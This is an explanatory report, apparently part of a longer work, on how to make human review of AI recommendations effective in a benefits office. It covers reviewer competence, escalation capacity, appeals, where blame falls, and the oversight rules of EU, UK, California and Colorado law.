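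The official also needs the original evidence. The AI's summary, "Income exceeds the limit by 300 euros", is true but leaves out the fact that decides the claim. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with help from a machine-learning system. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An official who gets only the AI's account could be misled in the same way, so the file should contain the payslip, the rule and a note of what Maria doubts. The official should also be free to seek new evidence, for example by phoning the employer.

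*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who direct groups of drones in emergencies, recommends logging both the decision an operator approves and the information the operator could see at the time. An office that did this could later tell whether an official had overlooked a document, such as a payslip, or never had access to it.

### Measuring competence

Sterz and colleagues don't list competence as a separate condition because they see it as helping a person meet the other conditions. An office should still test it directly, since a job title is a poor predictor of who catches errors.

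People vary widely in how well they recognise faces, even though most of them do it every day. In a 2026 study, David Dobolyi and colleagues gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared human judgements of facial similarity with those of six face-recognition systems. According to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026), the people who scored highest on the test were much more likely to judge similarity as the algorithms did. Police forces and other users often have a person confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but Dobolyi points out that an average person may be no better than the model. He argues that organisations need to measure each person's performance at the task, as they do with an AI model.

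The study measured agreement with the algorithms, not how many false matches people caught. Someone whose judgments of faces resemble an algorithm's might even share some of its mistakes. The study is still good evidence against assuming that any human reviewer is good enough. In the earlier bail study, too, years of experience didn't predict which judges made better decisions.

The benefits office could give its senior officials seeded cases, as it does its reviewers. An official who is excellent at self-employed accounts may know little about disability supplements, so the office would do better to send each type of claim to whoever handles that type well than to whoever is most senior.

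### Why the team needs spare capacity

Suppose the senior team can handle an average of μ cases a day, and an average of λ cases arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision, in working days, is

average time = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

The benefits office handles 200 claims each working day. The table shows what happens if the senior team can decide 50 a day.

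| Claims escalated per day | Share of all claims | Average time per case | Cases in hand on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 0.1 day | 4 |
| 45 | 22.5% | 0.2 day | 9 |
| 49 | 24.5% | 1 day | 49 |
| 50 or more | 25% or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When a team that can review 50 cases a day goes from receiving 40 a day to 49, each case takes ten times as long to finish, including the wait. Cases arrive unevenly, and the team can't use spare time in a quiet morning to review eight claims that arrive together in the afternoon, so a backlog forms. With 20% of its capacity to spare, the team soon catches up, but with 2% to spare, it may still be working through the backlog when the next rush arrives.

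Two of the escalation rules discussed earlier would affect this team's backlog very differently. Escalating the 200 claims a week with the lowest confidence scores would send the team 40 a day, which it can manage. Escalating every claim with a score of 95% or lower would send it 60 a day, so the backlog would grow by 10 claims a day and reach 200 after four weeks.

Shrinking an escalation team because it is busy only 80% of the time can cause long delays. If 40 cases arrive each day, cutting the team's capacity from 50 cases a day to 41 would save 18% of the staff time, but the average case would take a full day instead of a tenth of one.

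The formula treats the team as a single desk, with random arrivals and cases of varying length. If five officials work side by side, each case takes longer even on a quiet day, but delays still rise sharply near full capacity. Some cases also take much longer than the average. At 49 cases a day, about one in 20 takes more than three days.

The office can protect the claimants whom delay would harm most by handling their cases first. If 10 of the 49 daily cases are urgent and the team drops other work for them, the urgent cases take about 12 minutes on average, and the others take 1.25 eight-hour days instead of 1.

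### Seconds per claim

A team that can't keep up may clear its backlog by checking less. In an extreme alleged case, plaintiffs suing Cigna, an American health insurer, say its doctors used a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report*, 2025).

They sued after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. Its main finding, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, was that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica also reported that one doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, according to Courthouse News.

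Reviewing 60,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 20 hours. At one minute each, it would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. If the figures are right, the doctor can't have read the patients' files, whatever authority the doctor had to approve a claim.

Cigna called the reporting "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The judge's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. It dismissed three plaintiffs, whose claims Cigna said PxDx had not evaluated. At that stage a judge considers only whether the allegations could support a legal claim, not whether they are true. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows the two sides were still gathering evidence in August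 2026.

### Independence and protection

An official who approved the original refusal has a reason to defend it. An official new to the claim also has a reason to defend it if their manager has promised to cut spending. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also correct unfairness in the AI's ranking. These duties conflict because correcting the ranking could mean inviting people who look less suitable.

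Research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that loyalty to an employer can affect reviewers' decisions. In experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some participants saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A second opinion from the same department may therefore repeat the first decision for the same reasons. The EDPS also discusses a proposal to rotate people out of oversight roles after a fixed term, so that they don't come to identify with the organisation they are checking.

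Reviewers also need to be able to escalate without being penalized, because a path they are afraid to use doesn't help. Suppose Maria has a quota of 20 claims a day and escalated claims don't count towards it. Each time she escalates one, she has to process another to meet her quota. The office should count a claim as done once she has passed it on with a clear question.

Sterz and colleagues point out that requiring people to explain their decisions can make them more attentive but can also discourage overrides. Escalation should therefore require less certainty than an override. For example, a reviewer should be able to escalate a case because they can't tell whether a payment is back pay.

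Toyota's car factories make escalation routine. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix it in time. The worker doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong before pulling the cord.

Reviewers may also want to ask a colleague before they escalate. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, the experts who checked an AI's grading wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and a way to compare notes with other reviewers. A quick conversation could settle many of a reviewer's doubts and save the senior team's time.

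### When the appeal comes too late

In 2020 the UK government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm that combined teachers' assessments with data such as each school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.

Ofqual had expected some of the results to be wrong. In *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, Roger Taylor gave the example of bright students at schools with historically low results. Ofqual estimated that this problem affected about 0.2% of grades but couldn't tell in advance which ones needed changing, so it relied on appeals. A later official review, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that there had been little human review of individual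 results before students received them.

The main weakness was that the process had no way to protect students while they waited for an appeal. The Office for Statistics Regulation noted that decisions about young people's lives were made on the day the grades came out. A student who lost a university place that day could win an appeal weeks later and still not get the place back.

The path also relied on students to realise they had a case. Taylor's evidence in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020) shows that Ofqual was exploring ways for exam boards to contact students who probably had good grounds for appeal. According to the education magazine Tes, a parliamentary report had warned before the results came out that disadvantaged pupils and those without family support risked being shut out of the route for challenging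 bias.

The rules for appeals were also unsettled when students got their results. On the day Scotland changed its policy on similar grades, the education secretary had decided that students in England could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual agreed the details with his office but didn't publish them until about 3 p.m. on Saturday 15 August, two days after the A-level results, which many students need for university. The education secretary objected that evening, and Ofqual withdrew the rules the same night. On Sunday evening, Ofqual decided to use the teachers' grades instead.

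Outside experts couldn't make up for these problems. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but was asked to accept non-disclosure agreements and had little involvement.

Taylor doubted that a better appeals process would have saved the policy, because students wouldn't accept a lower grade without a chance to sit the exam. That seems right for the policy as a whole, but a student with a wrong grade would still have benefited from a correction before universities filled their places.

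A benefits office has to choose what happens while each type of decision awaits review. If the AI recommends stopping someone's benefit of 95 euros a week, the office can keep paying until a senior official decides. Each week's delay then costs the office at most 95 euros, which it may recover, whereas a wrongful stop could cause the claimant to lose their home. If a large one-off payment looks fraudulent, it is usually safer to wait before paying. New claims are harder because there is no existing payment to continue, but the office could make a small provisional one. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on draft rules in Colorado, proposes a general principle of protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending.

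### An appeals route that met its deadlines

After Ofqual abandoned the algorithm's lower grades, a much narrower appeals route worked fairly well. Schools could appeal if an exam board had made a procedural mistake or the data contained an error. An exam board employee looked at the case first. If the school disagreed with the result, it could ask for a decision from someone with no connection to the board.

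*Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and Project qualifications* (2021) gives official figures showing that exam boards received 3,625 appeals about the main school exams during the school year and upheld 83% of them. In the summer, the typical first review took about two weeks, and at least 97% of appeals met the six-week target.

About 91% of the appeals concerned incorrect data that schools had supplied, so the exam board usually had something definite to check. The independent stage was useful too, since about 50 of the roughly 115 cases that reached it led to a changed grade after the board's own staff had already looked at them. But only 3% of cases went that far, and they may have been unusually strong, so the figures don't show that the first stage was often wrong.

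Students couldn't use this route to dispute their teachers' judgement. They could complain about bias or malpractice, but those complaints didn't count as appeals, so they don't appear in the figures. Booth's *Appeals against 2020 grades stutter on eight months after fiasco* reports that some families were still fighting their grades long after the typical appeal had ended.

### Telling the people who run the system

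If the senior team overturns 12 refusals in a week because the AI counted back pay as income, 12 claimants get the right decision, but the AI will make the same mistake next week unless the team tells whoever can correct the system. Someone should group the reversals by cause, since notes in 12 separate files are easy to overlook.

The EDPS recommends linking reviewers' findings to system updates and training. It also suggests collecting complaints from the people affected and telling them what changed as a result. But a report helps only if someone acts on it. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in the United States, a pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the managers chose not to shut down the reactor. The benefits office should assign each recurring fault to someone who must fix it or explain why not by a set date.

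### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who can't change a decision may still have to answer for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

In the Three Mile Island accident, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Press coverage gave much less attention to the design of the control room and the managers' earlier decisions.

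Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. The human operator also contributed to the accident in another of her examples, in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, but also that Uber's system didn't do enough to ensure she was paying attention. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. It argues that putting a "human in the loop" of an AI system can similarly shift liability to users and contractors.

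Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which are three of their four conditions for effective oversight. An organisation therefore can't consistently claim that its review was effective and then excuse itself by saying that the reviewer had no real say. More than one person can be responsible, so a reviewer's carelessness doesn't excuse a manager who allowed only two minutes per file.

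A reviewer may also have formal power but no good reason to use it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) models a control room in which the alarm system is so much more reliable than the operator that the best policy is always to follow it. The model assigns zero causal responsibility to an operator who does so, because that operator contributes nothing to the outcome. The law may still hold the operator fully responsible. The result depends on the operator having nothing to add, so it wouldn't apply to Maria if she had a document that the AI lacked.

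People overseeing a system seem to sense when they have no meaningful choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system involved in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than those with one. A benefits reviewer who feels the same way may be less inclined to look for errors, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

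When a wrong refusal gets through, the EDPS advises looking for causes in the system before asking why an individual failed to stop it. The office can work through the eight tests. If Maria had the payslip, the time and the authority, and ignored the back pay anyway, it is fair to hold her responsible. If the payslip was in a database she couldn't open, the office should fix her access, because warning Maria would still leave the next reviewer unable to see the payslip.

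### Drills and records

Seeded cases show whether a reviewer notices an error. A drill follows the case the rest of the way. The office creates an invented claimant, gives the claim a wrong recommendation that should lead to escalation, and records when each step happens:

- Maria escalates the claim.
- The system puts the refusal letter on hold.
- A senior official opens the file and corrects the decision.
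- The person who runs the AI system learns about the error.

Some drills should take place at bad times, such as late on a Friday or when the usual official is on leave. Others should involve several invented claims with the same fault, to see whether anyone notices the pattern and suspends the AI's recommendations. On a smaller scale, the EDPS suggests asking reviewers short questions about imagined situations to keep them alert.

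A few successful drills are weak evidence that an escalation path works. If the office runs one a month for a year and all 12 succeed, the path could still be failing about one time in five. But the office can learn a lot from a single failure, for example that the hold doesn't stop letters already in the print queue.

For real cases, the office should measure the time from the first escalation until the claimant receives the final decision. It should include cases that are still open, because leaving them out makes the average delay look shorter when difficult cases are stuck. It should also compare the delay with how long the claimant can wait. The exam boards' six-week target gave them plenty of time but was far too long for a student whose university place depended on the answer.

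The reversal rate is the share of escalated cases in which the senior official changes the outcome. Suppose 200 escalated claims contain 35 wrong recommendations, and the official overturns 60% of those and 2% of the correct ones. That makes about 24 reversals, a rate of 12%. A rate near zero could mean reviewers escalate too readily or senior officials approve everything. The office has to reread some files to find out which.

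What the office counts also matters. In the school appeals, exam boards upheld 83% of appeals but changed only 18% of the challenged grades, because one appeal could cover many students.

The office can learn more from the reversal rate by comparing quiet days with busy ones. If officials reverse 12% of cases on quiet days and 5% on busy days, and the mix of claims is similar, they are probably rushing on the busy days. With 40 cases a day, ten days of each kind would be enough to distinguish a difference that large from chance.

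## What laws and technical standards require of human review

The main laws on human review mostly deal with the reviewer's position, such as whether they understand the AI's output and have the authority to reject it. None of these laws sets an override rate, and the percentages in some compliance guides to the EU's AI Act are the guides' own. The laws also don't expressly require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

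### Five sets of rules and their status

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European regulators explained what kind of human involvement takes a decision outside this restriction.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 14, on human oversight, is already law, but organisations don't have to comply yet. A July 2026 amendment moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as benefits, hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

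The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules have applied since February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on them in March 2026. It also has older guidance on AI and a toolkit for audits.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares rules in California and Colorado that take effect on 1 January 2027. California's apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. Colorado's apply to organisations of any size and, unlike California's, cover public benefits. Colorado adopted its detailed rules in November 2026, but a court order has paused enforcement.

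| | EU AI Act | EU GDPR | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | People with competence and training | Someone competent to change the decision | Someone competent to go against the AI | Someone who can interpret the output | Someone with expertise in the subject |
| When | While the system is in use | Before the decision, or on request | Before the decision, or on request | Before the decision, or on appeal | Before the decision, and again on request |
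| Authority | To override the output or stop the system | To change the decision | To go against the recommendation | To make or change the decision | To make an independent review and decide on it |
| Time | Not stated | Not stated | Manageable caseloads | Not stated | Time reasonably necessary |
| Information | The system's limits and how to read its output | All relevant data | Available data and other relevant factors | The output and other relevant information | Substantial information besides the output |
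| Records | System logs, for at least six months | No specific record of the review | Overrides and the reasons for them | Not part of the test | Evidence that the review took place |

Some of these entries come from regulators' guidance and have less legal force than the rest. In the GDPR column, they are the entries on the reviewer's competence and authority and on the information. In the UK column, they are almost all the entries except the right to ask for human intervention. Colorado's entries about the first review also differ from the others because they list evidence an organisation can use to show that the AI didn't influence a decision.

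### When human involvement counts

Under the 2018 guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if the person reviewing it routinely applies the system's results without any real influence on them. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone click "approve" on every decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case began when a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

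The judgment makes it risky to rely on the formal division of work between a system and a reviewer. A benefits office that accepts nearly every recommendation might have trouble showing that its reviewers decide anything. But the court set no limit on the acceptance rate, and that rate alone would be poor evidence. If 95% of the AI's recommendations are right, a reviewer who studies every file and makes no mistakes will accept 95% of them. How far the judgment extends beyond credit scoring is also unsettled.

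Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would normally need a law that authorises its solely automated decisions.

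The UK has relaxed this rule and now lets organisations make most significant decisions without human involvement, provided they tell the people affected about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health, so a benefits office that considers disability would often have to meet them.

Under the 2025 Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't fully define the phrase, but organisations must consider how far a decision relies on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations. Under the ICO's older guidance, reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other factors and have real power to depart from it. Under its audit toolkit, they also need manageable caseloads.

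The ICO's findings on recruitment show why a human check at the end of a process may come too late. In 2024 it reported on audits of companies that supply AI hiring tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. A manager who reviewed the remaining applications, however carefully, would never see the candidates who had been filtered out.

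California has the clearest test of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision. The rules cover a tool only if the business uses its output without such involvement. For covered decisions, the business must generally let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result, though Zweifel-Keegan notes exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

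This gives businesses a reason to employ capable reviewers, but the applicant's opt-out and appeal both depend on one judgement about whether the reviewer passes the test. If the reviewer narrowly passes, the business owes the applicant neither. The test also doesn't measure how well the reviewer performs, so Maria, who catches 30 errors out of 50, and Jonas, who catches 11, could both pass.

### The AI Act and automation bias

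Article 14 divides responsibility between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
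- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could arguably include enough time for review, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. These logs record how the system operates and don't have to show whether a reviewer opened supporting documents such as payslips.

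The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, but the duty it creates is modest. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) note that the Act requires suppliers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't directly regulate the bias. They also argue that its focus on suppliers pays too little attention to the setting in which people work. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen but can't control how many claims a benefits office requires each reviewer to finish in a week.

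Skitka's experiment supports their concern, because training that explained people's typical errors only partly reduced those errors. A supplier could therefore explain automation bias well and still leave much of it uncorrected. Proving a breach would also be hard, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation may have been fully aware of the bias.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities. The Act doesn't require a second person to review benefit claims.

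It also exempts some systems used after a person has finished an assessment, such as those that flag decisions that differ from past practice. This favors an order of work similar to judge-first review. However, the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so many systems for assessing claimants wouldn't qualify.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law covers an AI output that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Nobody can directly observe whether an output affected the outcome, and reviewers are often unaware of an AI's influence, as the experiment with causal-inference specialists showed. Colorado deals with this by presuming that the AI had an influence unless the organisation proves otherwise.

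Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article on hiring, quotes the adopted text. The presumption applies when the AI produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviews it before or during the decision. To rebut it, the organisation can show that the decision-maker:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the AI's output
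- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to carry out their own review
- had expertise in the subject
- made a decision that differed from the AI's output.

The rules include an example of a hiring manager who looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of this review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list can't rebut it.

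The benefits office's evidence would be a record of which documents Maria opened, how long she spent on the file and what she concluded. If a proper check takes 12 minutes and her quota allows five, the office would find it hard to argue that she had enough time. This makes Colorado's rule more useful than one that covers only formal authority, because a quota is easy to verify.

The last item on the list is about overrides, but it seems to refer to the decision in dispute. If so, an office couldn't defend one refusal by citing a 5% override rate elsewhere. That would be sensible, since Maria and Jonas have the same rate. It would also give the office less reason to collect token overrides.

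### How the presumption took shape

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two versions of the test. Under the first, a factor was negligible only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, it could be negligible if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role. If a reviewer relied mainly on a claimant's payslips but used the AI's recommendation to settle some remaining doubt, the recommendation would count under the first version but might not under the second.

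The October draft used the second version, which is easier on organisations. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed this on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, but objected to the draft's presumption. It applied when the reviewer's decision was consistent with the AI's output. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy, because the presumption also applies to a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer independently.

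He is right that agreement with the AI proves little. A reviewer who decides 1,000 claims without seeing the AI's answers, and gets 950 right, will agree with a 95%-accurate AI on at least 900 of them. But a presumption can be rebutted, and the organisation is much better placed than the claimant to show how it reached a decision. This shouldn't be very difficult for an office that keeps ordinary records of its reviews. Without such records, even the office can't tell whether its reviewers agreed with the AI independently.

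EPIC, an American privacy group, and two other consumer organisations had the opposite worry, that the drafts would let organisations evade responsibility. The law's structure gives this concern some support. An organisation that rebuts the presumption for a decision doesn't have the duties that depend on the AI's influence, including the duty to offer a human review. The organisation will often be the first to judge whether its own evidence is good enough, and a claimant who never hears about the AI can't easily dispute that judgement.

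The first August version would also have expressly accepted evidence that the decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's output. Such a record would presumably still help to show an independent review under the adopted rules. Judge-first review has had mixed results in experiments, so it may be more useful to an organisation as legal evidence than as a way of catching errors.

The law also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. This keeps ordinary office software out of the rules. But a summary can influence a decision as much as a score, for example by leaving out that some of a person's income was back pay.

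### What a refused claimant can ask for

If an AI output materially influences a refusal, the organisation has 30 days to send the person an explanation. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires the explanation to describe the roles of the AI and any human reviewer, and to give specific reasons for the outcome. An organisation that can't accurately explain the main reasons doesn't comply. If the organisation is cutting an existing subsidy, the explanation must also give the date the cut takes effect.

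One of the draft's sample letters tells a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". A reader would reasonably assume that someone checked the evidence. An office should use such a sentence only if its records show what the reviewer did.

The person can then ask for a human review, which the organisation must offer as far as is commercially reasonable. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the organisation 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review, and bar AI from assisting. The statute requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The law firm Seyfarth describes the review in the August version as a staffed and documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. Crenshaw objected that the October draft was still more prescriptive than the statute.

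Banning AI from the second review prevents its recommendation from influencing the reviewer again. The benefits office could go further than the rules and make this review blind, so that the first decision and the first reviewer's notes don't influence the result either.

The office would also need enough staff. If 30 refused claimants a week asked for a review and each review took an hour without AI, staff would spend 30 hours a week on reviews. If the office used the full 45 days for every case, about 190 cases would be open at any time. The office would still have to decide what happens to payments in the meantime.

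### The pause on enforcement

Colorado's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. In early December, Staney described them as adopted but not yet final. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but nobody faces penalties under it for now.

The pause comes from a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against the state AI law that the current one replaced. A court order of 27 April 2026, quoted by the law firm Proskauer, bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules under the old law or any replacement. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also protects organisations from later penalties and investigation for alleged violations during the pause.

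Even after the pause, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations will have 60 days to correct a violation. The law gives refused claimants no new right to sue. Crenshaw had asked for the obligations to begin at least a year after the final rules were published. The department had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapted, which he considered too vague to plan around.

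### Draft technical standards

Laws such as the AI Act describe what a reviewer must be able to do but leave most of the design to suppliers. Two draft standards are meant to help with that design. ISO/IEC 42105 gives international guidance on human oversight of AI systems, and the European prEN 18229-3 covers oversight under the AI Act.

The European draft could have more legal effect than the ISO guidance. If the European Commission accepts the finished standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators must presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. A supplier could still choose another method but would have to show that it works as well. ISO guidance creates no such presumption under the Act, but it can give organisations outside the EU, or those that use AI without building it, a shared vocabulary and a starting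 point for their own procedures.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that European standards refer to current research on automation bias. This would make the requirements easier to update, since revising a standard is usually simpler than amending a law. A standard could also fill the largest gap in Article 14 by requiring suppliers to test whether typical reviewers notice errors when using the screens they will work with.

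Even a good standard for suppliers would cover only part of the problem. A system could pass every test with rested reviewers who have ten minutes per claim, but the benefits office could give its own reviewers only two minutes. The office would have to repeat the test under its own conditions to learn how well its review works.

### Green's objection to oversight laws

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a person keep discretion over the outcome, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, when research suggests that people mostly can't.

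He thinks such policies can do more harm than good. An agency can more easily adopt a flawed or controversial system if it promises critics that a person will catch the system's mistakes. When that person fails, the blame falls on a front-line official rather than on whoever bought or built the system. The policy gives the public a false sense of security and makes the system look legitimate without improving it.

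In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, although the company behind it kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and stressed that it must not determine the sentence. The court accepted the score partly because judges were free to disagree with it, but neither that freedom nor the warnings ensured that a judge could recognise a wrong score.

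Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it. They would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and approve or reject it. For the benefits office, this could mean a trial with seeded cases before the system handles real claims. If reviewers caught only 11 of 50 errors, the office couldn't cite human review to justify the system.

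Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list purposes of human review besides catching errors, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity and taking responsibility. They criticise lawmakers for adding a person to a system without specifying that person's role. A claimant may reasonably want someone to hear about her illness even if the final decision is no more accurate. This reason justifies reviews in which the claimant gets a hearing, but it does little to justify review by an official who approves 100 files a week and never speaks to anybody.

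Laux accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies have long assumed the same of officials, and rely on institutions that don't depend on any one person being reliable. He proposes six principles for human oversight: justification, fixed terms of office, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability that courts can enforce, and transparency.

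In a benefits office, this could mean that senior reviewers serve for a fixed term, that two people decide the most serious cases, and that claimants can challenge a refusal in court. These proposals are plausible, but each has a drawback. Fixed terms remove people who have learned to read difficult payslips. Joint decisions take more staff time and help only if the two reviewers think independently.

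Green and Laux both want institutions to make up for the weaknesses of individual reviewers. They differ mainly on what should happen when nobody can show that the review works. Green would have the agency do without the algorithm, whereas Laux concentrates on improving the oversight. Green's approach seems right for decisions such as stopping someone's only income, where a wrong decision can do lasting harm before anyone corrects it. It is less convincing when officials make more mistakes without the AI than with it.

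Colorado's rules partly follow Green's proposal by requiring an organisation to produce evidence about its review. However, the evidence concerns conditions such as time and authority, and an office could meet all of them with reviewers who miss most errors. Also requiring detection rates from seeded cases would bring the rules closer to what he proposes.
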